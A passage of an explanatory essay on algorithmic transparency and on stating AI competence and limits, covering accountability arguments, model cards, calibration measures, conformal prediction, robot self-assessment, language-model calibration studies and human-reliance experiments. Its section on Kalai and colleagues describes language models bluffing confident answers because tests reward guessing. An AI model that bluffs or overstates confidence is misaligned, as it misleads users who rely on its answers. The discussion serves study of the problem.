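The Houston evidence fits an argument that Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, made a year later about software in general. Kroll thinks that calling a computer system inscrutable is a category error, meaning that it applies a description to the wrong kind of thing. People built the system for a purpose, judged it good enough for that purpose, and put it to use. They had reasons, good or bad, and others can demand to hear them. If nobody hears those reasons, the cause is the power that the people in control have over those affected, not the complexity of the tool.

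Critics often ask for the code and the data, and Kroll cites Frank Pasquale's book *The Black Box Society* (2015) as an example. Kroll thinks this request is too narrow. He would ask who set the requirements and how, which alternatives they rejected and why, and how anyone knows that the system meets the requirements in practice. Houston could have answered all of these questions without SAS's code, though its answer to the last would have been that nobody had checked.

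Kroll describes two ways to understand a system. One is to examine its design, including the documents and tests that responsible developers produce. In fields such as aviation, engineers also write an assurance case, a document meant to convince a sceptical expert that the system works as intended. The other way is to measure the system's inputs, its outputs and their effects on people, which outsiders can sometimes do when the owners won't share information. ProPublica's study of COMPAS took this approach. Kroll prefers both to a demand that the system explain each output, because a plausible explanation can make people believe a wrong answer.

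Most of this seems right for complaints about withheld information and about who answers for a system. A bank can't excuse itself by saying that nobody understands its model, because the bank decided to use it. But the argument proves less about learned models than Kroll claims. People can judge a system fit for its purpose and be wrong, or not know what it does. The X-ray network, for example, had learned to look for a metal letter on the film, and its developers didn't know. They could have written down their requirements, recorded the alternatives they rejected and tested the network on thousands of films from the same hospital, and they would still have described it as a pneumonia detector in every document, without hiding anything.

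Kroll grants that learning methods are generally hard to understand at the level of mechanism, but he calls this barrier illusory because the developers chose those methods and could have run careful experiments. He would call the use of an inadequate system malpractice. This blames the right people, but it doesn't make the system easier to understand. He also says that a system's mechanisms can always be examined and explained. Anyone can examine 25 million parameters, but explaining them is much harder, and near the end of the paper he admits that how to test machine-learning systems from the inside was "far from settled". Researchers have made progress since 2018. In 2025, for example, OpenAI traced small circuits, but it did so in networks trained specially to be easier to read.

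Changes in systems have also made the argument harder to apply. It works best for a system with one purpose and a specification to check it against. A company that releases a general language model can't list everything people will do with it, so there is no single purpose to judge its fitness against. Kroll could reply that whoever uses the model for a particular purpose must justify that use. That rule is sensible, but a hospital or bank that has to follow it may know much less about the model than its developer does.

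### Can people act on what they learn?

If the complaint is about power, publishing information may not be enough. In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), Ananny and Crawford object to the assumption that people who can see a system can also know how it works and govern it. They list ten limits of transparency as an ideal, of which three matter most here. People can see something without understanding it, as a Houston teacher would have if SAS had published its code. Disclosure can be separated from power, so that everyone learns of a wrong but nothing happens to those responsible. And an organisation can withhold nothing but disclose so much that readers never find the part that matters, as a school district might if it answered a question about one score with 40,000 pages.

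Kroll also makes the point about power, noting that a system can stay opaque even when the necessary data are available, simply because the authorities don't act on them. Kemper and Kolkman (2019) put a similar condition in the subtitle of *Transparent to whom?*, "No algorithmic accountability without a critical audience". The Houston teachers had such an audience in their union, which had more than 6,100 members and could pay for experts and a lawsuit. A teacher acting alone with the same papers would probably have failed.

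The usual reply is that people still can't hold anyone to account for what they don't know about. This is true, but accountability doesn't require full disclosure, since the Houston case went as it did without SAS disclosing its method. The teachers still had to learn that the scores existed, that the district was using them to remove people, and that it wasn't checking them. The third fact came out because the lawsuit obliged the district to answer written questions. The reply is therefore a reason to keep publishing information, even though Ananny and Crawford's limits are reasons not to rely on publication alone.

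### Who gains from secrecy?

Organisations usually defend secrecy by saying that disclosure would do harm. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, ask whether the organisations are the right people to judge that. A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the agent, acts on behalf of another, the principal, but knows more about the job and has interests of its own. For example, a builder can save money by leaving out some of the insulation, because the homeowner can't see inside the walls. Cofone and Strandburg treat the public as the principal. Public agencies are obviously its agents. Cofone and Strandburg argue that private firms are also its agents, for some purposes, when they decide about jobs, housing, education or credit, because the law gives them duties such as not discriminating.

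An agent of this kind can let the public down when it designs a system, for example by working harder on errors that might embarrass it than on errors nobody will notice. If a court releases someone who then commits a crime, the newspapers report it, but few people hear about a jailed defendant who would have done no harm if released. The agent can also let the public down when someone asks for information, because disclosure exposes it to lawsuits, bad publicity and the expense of improving the system, while others get most of the benefit. Cofone and Strandburg conclude that organisations shouldn't be left to decide for themselves what to disclose.

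They don't deny that disclosure has costs. One is *gaming*, in which people change something about themselves to look more deserving than they are. They think this is a serious risk only under four conditions:

- the system relies on an imperfect stand-in for what the organisation really wants to know;
- people can change the characteristic that it measures;
- changing it is worth the cost to them;
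- the change improves their score without making them any more deserving.

The invented bank that refused people with low phone batteries meets all four, because anyone can plug in a phone. Loomis's 12 arrests don't meet the second, because even if Northpointe had published the weight it gives to earlier arrests, no defendant could have used it to reduce their number. Publishing the weights on answers that people can change or lie about would be riskier.

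The other harm is to innovation, since competitors could copy a method without paying to develop it. Cofone and Strandburg think this argument is often weak for systems that make decisions. If an agency pays a firm to build a system for it, the price already covers the research. Trade secrecy also normally ends when rivals take the product apart or invent it independently. They can hardly do that with a system whose results are scattered among thousands of individuals and whose training data only one organisation holds. Cofone and Strandburg quote Pasquale's view that there is little evidence that losing this secrecy would reduce innovation. SAS had a better case than most, because Houston had licensed an existing product and SAS also supplied one to Tennessee. But markets reward good products only if buyers can tell which ones are good, and Houston kept buying scores it never checked.

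They weigh these costs against the benefits of disclosure. It lets regulators check whether an organisation is obeying the law, people find and correct errors and bias, and those affected challenge a decision. It can also help rivals build something better and applicants become more deserving, for instance by improving their financial habits.

They propose starting with information that gives little away, such as how often a system is wrong, in which direction and for whom. Suppose a lender's model wrongly refuses 4 in 100 reliable borrowers from one group and 12 in 100 from another. Publishing those figures reveals nothing about the model's weights. Under the proposal, such a gap would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, perhaps only to an auditor, and the lender could try to rebut it. The lender would need that chance because a gap doesn't show what caused it, as with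 ProPublica's figures for COMPAS.

The proposal depends on somebody knowing the error rates. A lender can count the borrowers who defaulted, but it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Cofone and Strandburg also assume, for the purposes of their argument, that disclosure to the public or to an oversight body leads to accountability, though they acknowledge that achieving this is a complex problem. Ananny and Crawford attack that assumption, which is more plausible for an auditor with legal powers than for the public.

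### The companies that supply the models

The same questions arise for companies that develop general-purpose models for others to build on. Cofone and Strandburg argue that a company can disclose a great deal about even the most technically opaque system, and cite the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Bommasani and colleagues introduced in 2023. The index rates developers on whether they publish details such as where their training data came from, how much computing power they used and how they distribute the model. A company can answer such questions without understanding how the model works internally, so a complaint that it refuses to answer is about withheld information.

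The European Union has made some of this compulsory. Under its AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for regulators, give businesses that build on a model the information they need to understand its capabilities and limits, and publish a summary of the content they trained it on. The law gives different audiences different information, much as Cofone and Strandburg recommend. But if a school district builds a teacher-rating tool on such a model and decides to dismiss everyone who scores below −2, the provider may never learn of that rule and so be unable to document it. The teachers will have to get that information from the district.

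## How can a machine's competence and limits be explained?

In *The Singularity* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Dennett worried about "basically clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence", and dismissed the fear that machines more intelligent than us will take over. People tend to credit a useful program with understanding it doesn't have. They ask it to do things its designers never intended, and trust the results when they shouldn't. But Dennett thought that if a diagnostic system proved better than human experts, doctors would have a moral duty to use it.

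In *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?* (2019), Dennett proposed that makers be required to reveal the sorts of question their systems can't responsibly answer, much as television drug advertisements list side effects, and face heavy penalties if they "overlooked" flaws. Operators would need a licence, as pharmacists and crane operators do, and to get one they would have to be able to spot a system's weaknesses themselves. Dennett thought that pressure from insurers could make developers search hard for gaps. Maden (2024), in *What Happens When Machines Become Smarter than People?*, quotes a harsher passage from Dennett's 2017 book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, in which Dennett says developers should go to jail if their systems deliberately conceal such gaps.

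Makers could draw up such a list without knowing how the system works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, but they could still learn which patients it harmed. Dennett thought the inner workings of AI systems were impossible to understand in practice, but like Kroll, he didn't think this excused their makers.

A law that punishes only deliberate concealment would give companies a reason not to test their software. A company that has never tested its X-ray software on films from bedside machines has nothing to conceal, so it could not be punished. Punishing companies for overlooking flaws would remove that reason, but a court would then have to decide how hard they should have looked.

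The comparison with drugs also has a weakness, which Dennett half admits when he calls the lists of side effects comically long. A radiologist who gets 300 warnings with her software won't remember them, and they may do more to protect the maker in court than to help her. The problem is worse for a general-purpose language model, because people can ask it anything and the list of questions it can't answer is endless. A useful statement of limits therefore has to summarise them or appear only when it applies.

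*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) sets out principles written for NIST, the American standards agency. Under the first three, a system should give reasons that are understandable and accurate. Under the fourth, *knowledge limits*, it should operate only in the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output. The paper gives the example of a program that identifies bird species. If the program is given a picture of an apple, it should reply that it can't find a bird. If the picture shows a bird but is too blurry, it should say so and decline to name the species.

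A typical classifier trained on 200 bird species divides a total probability of 1 among them, so it cannot answer "none of them" and might label an apple 70% robin. Catching the apple requires a separate check for pictures unlike those in the training data. A blurry bird requires only a threshold, such as declining to answer below 80% confidence, but the threshold is useful only if the confidence figure reflects how often the classifier is right.

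### What an average hides

The best-known written statement of competence is the *model card*, a document of one or two pages proposed by Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. It has nine sections:

- basic details of the model, such as its maker and version;
- intended uses;
- factors that may affect performance;
- the measures of performance;
- the test data;
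- the training data;
- the results;
- ethical considerations;
- caveats and recommendations.

The section on intended uses also lists uses to avoid, an idea borrowed from warning labels on food and toys. One example in the paper is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or part of one).

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to break test results down by groups of people, by instrument and by environment. Suppose the developers of the X-ray software test it on 1,000 films. It is right on 855 of the 900 films from the radiology department (95%) and on 65 of the 100 films from bedside machines (65%), so the brochure lists its accuracy as 92%. But the software is wrong seven times as often on bedside films, which are most of what a doctor on the wards sees. If half of another hospital's films came from bedside machines, the software would be right on only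 80% of them. The hospital could work that out from the two separate figures but not from the 92%.

Breaking test results down by one characteristic at a time may not be enough. Mitchell and colleagues cite a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors over its treatment of Black women. The judges pointed out that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for its factories, but the women it hired were white and the Black people were men. Test results can hide a problem in the same way. Suppose the software is right on 98% of films of younger men and older women, but on only 82% of films of older men and younger women, and the four groups are equally large. Its accuracy is then 90% for men, women, younger patients and older patients, so neither a table by sex nor a table by age shows the problem.

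Accuracy figures become less reliable as the films are divided into smaller groups. If the true accuracy on bedside films is 65%, a test on 100 of them will usually give a figure between about 56% and 74%. A test on only ten could easily give anything from 40% to 90%. A developer who wants reliable results for twenty combinations of age, sex and machine has to collect many more films.

Developers of large language models now publish longer documents, often called *system cards*, which describe a finished product and its safeguards as well as the model inside it. A card can report how well a smile detector does its one job, but this is harder for a model with thousands of uses. *EvalCards* (2025) notes that the original template predates such models and has no dedicated place for safety tests. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a format that combines the written report with logs of the test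 runs and information about the tests, and displays the results differently to different kinds of reader. Varying the display addresses a warning in *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (Mei, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) that requiring a company to disclose limits doesn't ensure that the disclosure is useful or that readers can understand it.

Readers also need to know how good the evidence behind a figure is. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025) proposes a four-level scale for how well people know a system's performance. At the first level, nobody knows it. The second requires a result on at least one similar task. For the third, developers must have tested the system systematically on the task in question and estimated at least one relevant measure of uncertainty. The fourth also requires them to measure how well people do the job with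 the system's help. A mediocre system can still reach a high level. Software with 99% accuracy on another country's X-rays would reach only the second level at a hospital that had never tested it, while software that a hospital had tested thoroughly and found to be 80% accurate could reach the third. The hospital might reasonably prefer the second product, since it would know which films to check.

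### How sure is it this time?

A doctor can't read from a model card whether the software is likely to be wrong about the particular film in front of her. For that she needs a confidence figure for each case, and the figure has to be calibrated. The usual measure of how badly a system falls short is the *expected calibration error*. One sorts $N$ cases into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more cases:

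$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of cases in bin $b$. The table applies the formula to 1,000 unusually difficult films, with invented figures.

| Stated confidence | Films | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of films |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 200 | 60% | 70% | 10 points | 2 points |
| 70–90% | 300 | 80% | 70% | 10 points | 3 points |
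| 90–100% | 500 | 96% | 90% | 6 points | 3 points |
| All | 1,000 | 84% | 80% | | 8 points |

The error is 8 percentage points, or 0.08. The software is only 4 points too confident on average, because its underconfidence in the first bin partly cancels its overconfidence in the other two. The error also depends on the choice of bins. If the developers put all 1,000 films into one bin, the error falls to 4 points without any change in the software.

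Confidence figures can have an expected calibration error of zero and still be nearly useless. This would happen if the software attached the figure "92% confident" to every one of the first 1,000 films, of which it got 92% right. It would be 27 points too confident on bedside films, and the doctor would learn nothing about which films to check. Stating 95% for films from the radiology department and 65% for bedside films would be much more helpful, but the calibration error would also be zero.

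ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, rely mainly on a different measure, the *Brier score*. It is the average of $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the stated confidence and $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so lower is better. The software that always states 92% scores about 0.074, and the software that distinguishes between the two kinds of film scores about 0.066. The Brier score also rewards honesty. A system whose answer has a 70% chance of being right can expect a score of 0.21 if it states 70%, but 0.30 if it claims to be certain. It has a disadvantage as well, which is that it combines calibration with accuracy, so a system can improve its score just by getting more answers right.

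### Declining to answer

Software can leave a case to a person when its confidence is low. On the 1,000 difficult films, the software makes 200 errors if it answers every time, an error rate of 20%. If it answers only when its confidence is at least 70%, it covers 800 films and gets 17.5% of them wrong. With a threshold of 90%, it covers 500 films and the error rate falls to 10%. A hospital can plot the error rate against the share of cases answered and use the curve to choose a threshold.

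The confidence figures don't have to be calibrated for this to work, as long as higher confidence generally goes with fewer errors. If the software halved every figure, the hospital could halve the threshold and get the same result. But somebody has to read the other 500 films, which are likely to include most of the hard ones. If those 500 mostly come from the wards, the patients there get little benefit from the software, and the published error rate of 10% doesn't apply to them.

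A related method, *conformal prediction*, lets the software give several possible answers, with a guarantee about how often the right one is among them. Suppose the software gives probabilities for pneumonia, heart failure and healthy lungs. The hospital collects 99 films with known diagnoses that the software was not trained on. For each film, it calculates a strangeness score, which is 1 minus the probability the software gave to the correct diagnosis. It then sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th, say 0.75, as its cut-off.

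For a new patient, the software lists every diagnosis whose strangeness score would be 0.75 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.25. If it gives pneumonia 0.62, heart failure 0.30 and healthy lungs 0.08, the list contains pneumonia and heart failure. In general, with $n$ films and an acceptable error rate $\alpha$, the hospital takes the score in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, and the guarantee is

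$$P(\text{the list contains the correct diagnosis}) \ge 1-\alpha$$

With 99 films and $\alpha = 0.1$, the position is the 90th and the guarantee is 90%. The guarantee holds because, if nothing sets the new film apart from the other 99, the score for its correct diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked together. The chance that it is among the lowest 90 is therefore at least 90%, and in that case the correct diagnosis is on the list.

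The guarantee holds even if the software is bad. Bad software produces long lists, and a doctor who sees all three diagnoses listed learns that the software can't distinguish between them. But the proof requires the films to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. If the hospital collected its 99 films in summer and the new patient arrives during a flu epidemic, or after the hospital has bought a new machine, the new score is no longer equally likely to take any place. The guarantee then no longer holds, and the doctor can't tell this from the list.

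The 90% is also an average over all patients, so it can hide poor results for one group, as the 92% did. If nine films in ten come from the radiology department, the list could contain the correct diagnosis for 92% of that department's patients and only 72% of ward patients, and still meet the guarantee. The hospital can fix this by calculating a separate cut-off for ward patients, if it suspects that these patients differ and has enough of their films.

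### Robots that estimate their own chances

A robot has to take many steps, and a mistake in one can ruin the rest, so a confidence figure for a single answer isn't enough. In *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) propose a framework called factorized machine self-confidence, in which a robot assesses its own competence for a task under five headings. Their main example is a delivery robot in uncertain and hostile surroundings. It plans with a *Markov decision process*, a mathematical description of the situations it could be in, the actions it could take, the probability that each action leads to each new situation, and the rewards for the results. A solver then looks for the plan with the highest expected reward.

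| Factor | What it measures | How the robot gets it | What an operator might read (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome assessment | Whether the likely results meet a standard that a person has set | By simulating the task many times and comparing the results with the standard | The parcel will probably arrive in time |
| Solver quality | Whether the planning method is good enough for this task | By comparing its results with a prediction of what a trusted solver would achieve | A much better route probably exists |
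| Model and data validity | Whether the robot's map and assumptions match the world | Not yet implemented | The map may be out of date |
| Alignment with user intent | Whether the rewards match what the operator wants | Not yet implemented | The plan favours speed over care of the parcel |
| Past experience | How the robot has done on similar tasks | Not yet implemented | No earlier deliveries in snow |

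For the first factor, suppose an operator wants the parcel delivered within 30 minutes. The robot simulates its plan 1,000 times and meets the deadline in 870 runs. The indicator depends on this success rate and on how far the results fall above or below the standard, so a plan that is sometimes two minutes late can rate better than one that sometimes loses the robot. The operator can set the standard and read the result without knowing how the planner works. Someone with a more urgent parcel could change 30 minutes to 15 and get a different answer for the same plan.

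The two factors that Israelsen and colleagues have implemented both depend on the robot's model of the world. If the map doesn't show that a road has flooded, the robot may drive safely along that road in all 1,000 simulations and report high confidence. The third factor, which they have not implemented, would reveal the mistake, so the framework is weakest where the operator most needs help. Reporting the factors separately is still useful, because low confidence in the solver calls for more computing time, while low confidence in the map calls for someone to inspect the area.

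An earlier robot had a simple way to recognise unfamiliar surroundings. Burghouts, Huizing and Neerincx (2020), in *Robotic self-assessment of competence*, used a neural network to turn each camera image into a list of numbers. The robot measured the distance $d$ between the current list and the most similar one in its memory, and calculated the probability that it knew the place:

$$P(\text{known}) = e^{-d^2/S^2}$$

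They used a large collection of photographs of places to set $S$ so that the typical distance between a photograph and its nearest neighbour gave a probability of 0.5. At twice that distance, the probability falls to about 0.06. If the result was too low, the robot asked a person whether it was doing its job well there and stored the answer.

They tested the method on finding people in images that a robot had recorded in an office building. In the corridors, where people stood in plain view, the person said the robot was doing well. In a lab room, where chairs and desks partly hid people, the person said it wasn't. On a second trip along the same route, the robot recognised both kinds of place and didn't need to ask. This was a small demonstration on a single route, and the method assumes that places that look alike are equally easy to work in. A crowded corridor might look familiar enough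 for the robot not to ask, even if people were hiding one another from the camera.

### How well do language models state their own limits?

The simplest way to learn how confident a language model is in an answer is to ask it for a percentage. This works even when a company doesn't let outsiders see the model's internal probabilities. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models, all from 2025 or earlier, to answer questions or judge given answers and to state their confidence. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and their accuracy averaged 79%. They were overconfident on hard tasks, such as logic puzzles from a law school entrance test, but mostly underconfident on easier ones, such as science questions.

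Michael and colleagues had the models guess the age at death of someone of a given sex who had already reached a certain age, a task that let them vary the difficulty without changing the subject. The models also had to state the probability that the guess would be right to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years, which the researchers could check against American life tables. When the guess had to be within one year, the average probability the models stated was 34.2%, while the true figure was 9.6%.

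Models trained to reason at length before answering had an average calibration error of 0.037 on this test, compared with 0.150 for ordinary chat models. Claude Haiku 3, a small model from 2024, was about 80% confident on average and right 53% of the time. Its overconfidence rose almost exactly in step with the difficulty of the question, which means its confidence hardly changed with difficulty. A model that gives 80% confidence whatever the question will be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, even if it has no general tendency toward overconfidence. A user who checks its confidence figures on easy questions will trust them too much on hard ones.

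ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models, the newest from early 2026, on 200 multiple-choice questions that they kept private so that no model could have trained on them. Some were about physical situations or arithmetic. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each question had four options, so a model that guessed at random and always said 25% would get a Brier score of 0.1875.

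Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103. One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute for each question, scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing with accurately stated confidence would have done. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, about what a model would score if it gave every answer with full confidence and got 37% of them wrong. It was also one of Google's newest models in the study, so buyers can't assume that a later release will score better.

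The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so the paper isn't quite right to describe the model with the lowest score as the best calibrated. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories. The comparison with people used a single volunteer, and developers have since released stronger models. Still, both studies found that the best models can give useful confidence figures when asked, and that some widely used models can't.

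Stating low confidence when asked is different from declining to answer, and most users never ask for a confidence figure. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite *AbstentionBench* (2025), which found that training models to reason can make them worse at declining questions that have no answer. This finding is compatible with the better calibration of reasoning models on the life-table questions, because a model could honestly report 30% confidence when asked but otherwise present the same answer as fact.

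Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame hallucinations, the plausible false statements that language models make, partly on how developers test models. They asked an open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess at a birthday has a chance of about 1 in 365 of earning the point, so guessing scores better on average than answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers who adjust their models to do well on such tests are rewarding them for guessing when they don't know the answer.

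Their remedy is to state a confidence target $t$ in the instructions and to deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. If a model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The average score from answering is above zero only if the model's chance of being right, $p$, is greater than the target, $t$. With a target of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper gives 2, but the formula gives 3.) A model with a 60% chance of being right would lose 0.6 points on average by answering and should decline, while one with an 80% chance would gain 0.2 and should answer. By changing the target, testers can see whether the model declines more often as the penalty rises, and how its error rate changes.

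The argument about incentives is convincing, since nobody would expect a student to leave blanks in an exam marked that way, but it doesn't show how much of the bluffing comes from the tests. Kalai and colleagues themselves argue that some errors would arise earlier, when a model learns from ordinary text. For example, if a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear only once, they would expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong at that stage. The incentives also don't explain why models are underconfident on easy questions, since the usual marking doesn't penalize high confidence.

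Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm a mistake does, which varies too much between uses for a general test to capture. They therefore accept somewhat arbitrary confidence targets, as long as the instructions state them. A deployer is better placed to choose a target. For example, a hospital could set 99% for questions about drug doses and 60% for questions about where to park, if the developer had trained the model to respond to the target and the hospital had checked that it did.

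## Do people rely on a machine more wisely when told its limits?

Telling a radiologist about a system's limits is useful only if it helps her make better use of the system's advice. Suppose (the figures are invented) that she and her X-ray software disagree about 100 films, and that the software is right about 70 and she is right about 30. If she accepts the software's answer 80% of the time, regardless of who is right, she will be right about 56 of the 70 films and 6 of the 30, or 62 in all. A general warning that the software makes mistakes might lead her to accept its answer only half the time. She would then be right about only 35 + 15 = 50 films, so the warning would have made her less accurate. A better warning would help her see when to accept the software's answer. If she accepted it on 63 of the 70 films and kept her own answer on 21 of the 30, she would be right about 84.

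Researchers use *over-reliance* to mean following wrong advice and *under-reliance* to mean rejecting correct advice. Either is easy to reduce by increasing the other, so an experiment that finds people more cautious after a warning hasn't yet shown that they rely on the machine more wisely.

### Can people learn where a machine fails?

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, use the term *error boundary* for the line between the cases a system gets right and the cases it gets wrong. This is different from the line between the films that the X-ray software flags and those it doesn't. To find out what makes an error boundary easy to learn, they had online workers play a game in which objects of different shapes, colours and sizes moved along an assembly line and an AI called Marvin suggested whether each was defective. The worker could accept the suggestion or press a button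 that computed the right answer. Accepting earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong, while the button earned nothing. The rule for defects was random, so workers could make money only by learning when to trust Marvin.

In one version, Marvin failed on small circles. One worker learned to override it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. She made most of her mistakes in the first 45 rounds, before working out that colour was irrelevant. Workers earned less when it took two rules to describe Marvin's failures, such as "red squares and small circles", than when it took one. They also tended to earn less when the objects had more features. By this standard, X-ray software that fails on older men and younger women has a complex error boundary, because describing its failures takes two rules with two conditions each.

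The consistency of the failures also mattered. When Marvin was always right outside the failing group and wrong on 70%, 85% or 100% of the objects inside it, the share of workers who chose well rose with practice, towards 100%. The share stayed close to 50% when Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects inside the group and 15% of those outside it.

The payments may explain part of that last result. Accepting advice that was right 85% of the time earned an average of only $0.85 \times 4 - 0.15 \times 16 = 1$ cent, compared with 4 cents for advice that was always right. Workers therefore had little to gain from learning to accept it, and an occasional loss of 16 cents could easily have discouraged them. Each condition also had only 25 workers, and Bansal and colleagues discarded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying, so the results may overstate how well the average worker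 performed. *Navigating AI Errors*, published in July 2026, notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI error.

These workers learned where Marvin failed without being told, because the game showed them the right answer after every round. A radiologist may wait weeks to learn whether a patient had pneumonia, or never find out, so she has to rely on a written statement of where the system fails. The game's results suggest that this statement should use features she can see and as few conditions as possible. "Unreliable on bedside films" would probably help her more than a slightly more accurate list of twelve combinations of age, sex and machine. Bansal and colleagues also suggest that developers should sometimes choose a slightly less accurate model if its failures are easier to learn.

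### Telling people where the advice is weak

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) told people where an AI tended to fail. They recruited 225 online participants for three tasks. Each participant labelled 30 items, either alone, with the AI's advice, or with the advice and short descriptions of how the AI performed on two groups of items on which it did poorly. The researchers simulated the AI so they could control its errors. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, two of five items from one weak group, and one of five from the other. Everyone who received advice was told that the AI was 90% accurate, but it was right on only 73% of the 30 items. The descriptions appeared beside items from the weak groups and gave either the AI's accuracy on that type of item or how often it confused two particular categories.

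| Task | Weak groups | Gain in accuracy from advice with descriptions, compared with working alone (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | Reviews under 50 words; reviews with more than three exclamation marks | 6 to 22 percentage points |
| Naming the scene in a satellite image | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | No significant difference |
| Naming a bird | Two species of wren; two species of woodpecker | 0 to 16 percentage points |

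Cabrera and colleagues conclude that descriptions can significantly improve decisions, but the gains in the table are over people who had no advice at all. People who had descriptions with the advice did not do significantly better overall in any of the three tasks than people who had the advice alone. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

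The description helped most clearly with the woodpeckers. People who saw only the AI's advice did worse on them than people working alone, presumably because they trusted the AI instead of looking at the bird. People who also saw the description did about as well as those working alone. The satellite images left little room for improvement, since people got about 90% of them right without help and noticed the AI's errors themselves.

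With the hotel reviews, the descriptions made no significant difference on the weak groups. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that participants knew the advice was probably wrong but didn't know what to do about it. Participants could have reversed it, because when there are only two possible answers, reversing advice that is right 20% of the time makes it right 80% of the time. Anyone who followed the AI on ordinary reviews and reversed its advice on both weak groups would have got 19 + 3 + 4 = 26 of the 30 right, or 87%. The participants did worse than the AI's own 73%. "20% accurate" therefore seems to be poor wording, and "when the program calls a review like this genuine, it is usually fake" might work better. The bird descriptions were more helpful in this respect, because people could also work out the likely right answer from the two species named.

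Describing the weak groups may also have made people trust the system's other answers more, which would make sense once they knew where the bad ones were. On ordinary reviews, advice alone raised accuracy by 3 to 24 points over working alone, and advice with descriptions raised it by 10 to 31. Those ranges overlap too much to be sure the descriptions made a difference.

### A confidence figure for every case

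Some failures follow no pattern simple enough to state, so users need a confidence figure for each case. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested such figures on 72 online participants. Participants guessed from eight facts, such as age, occupation and education, whether someone in the 1994 American census data earned more than $50,000 a year, and then chose between their own answer and a model's. Half of them saw how many times out of 10 the model was right about similar people, and the researchers had checked that these figures were well calibrated.

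Participants who were not shown the model's confidence switched to its answer about equally often regardless of how high it was. Those who were shown it switched much more often when it was over 80%, and seemed to switch slightly less often when it was under 60%. People should use confidence figures this way, but these participants' final answers were no more accurate.

The likely reason is that the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people. On average, participants were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, and the model was more accurate at every level of confidence. Overriding the model on a set of cases changes accuracy on that set by $h - m$, where $h$ is the share the person gets right and $m$ is the share the model gets right. In an invented example, if the model is right on 55% of its least confident cases and the person on 52%, overriding the model on all of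 them lowers accuracy on those cases by 3 percentage points. When the model was confident, people mostly agreed with it already, so seeing its confidence seldom changed their answers.

Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage by telling them that the model lacked marital status, the most informative of the eight facts. This made no significant difference. They also showed nine other people a chart of how much each fact had contributed to the prediction, instead of a confidence figure. These people were no more selective about when to switch than people with no extra information, though nine participants are too few to show whether such explanations help. The main experiment was also small, with nine people for each combination of conditions.

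A more recent experiment, reported in *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), included doctors, who each diagnosed 30 synthetic patients with advice from a simulated AI that always displayed its calibrated confidence. After each case, the doctors learned the right diagnosis and rated their trust in the AI. When their first diagnosis differed from the AI's, doctors whose trust was high switched to a wrong diagnosis 26% of the time, compared with 8% when trust was lower. Doctors whose trust was low rejected a correct diagnosis 68% of the time, compared with 40% otherwise. Doctors who trust the AI more may simply be more compliant, so these figures don't prove that trust caused the errors. But they do show that displaying calibrated confidence doesn't prevent such errors.

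Srinivasan and Thomason then showed people an argument for the AI's advice when their trust was low and an argument against it when their trust was high. Across the doctors and a separate group of laypeople answering science questions, this reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%. Forcing people to pause reduced over-reliance but not under-reliance.

These gains may be hard to reproduce in a hospital. The researchers knew how much people trusted the AI because they asked after every case, and their attempts to infer trust from behaviour weren't accurate enough. The AI's confidence and errors in the simulation were also random, regardless of how hard a case was, so the AI was often unsure about patients whom the doctors found easy. Those are the best cases for doctors to override it. In the census experiment, where the model had learned from real data,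 the cases that were hard for people were also hard for the model.

### Warnings that make people too cautious

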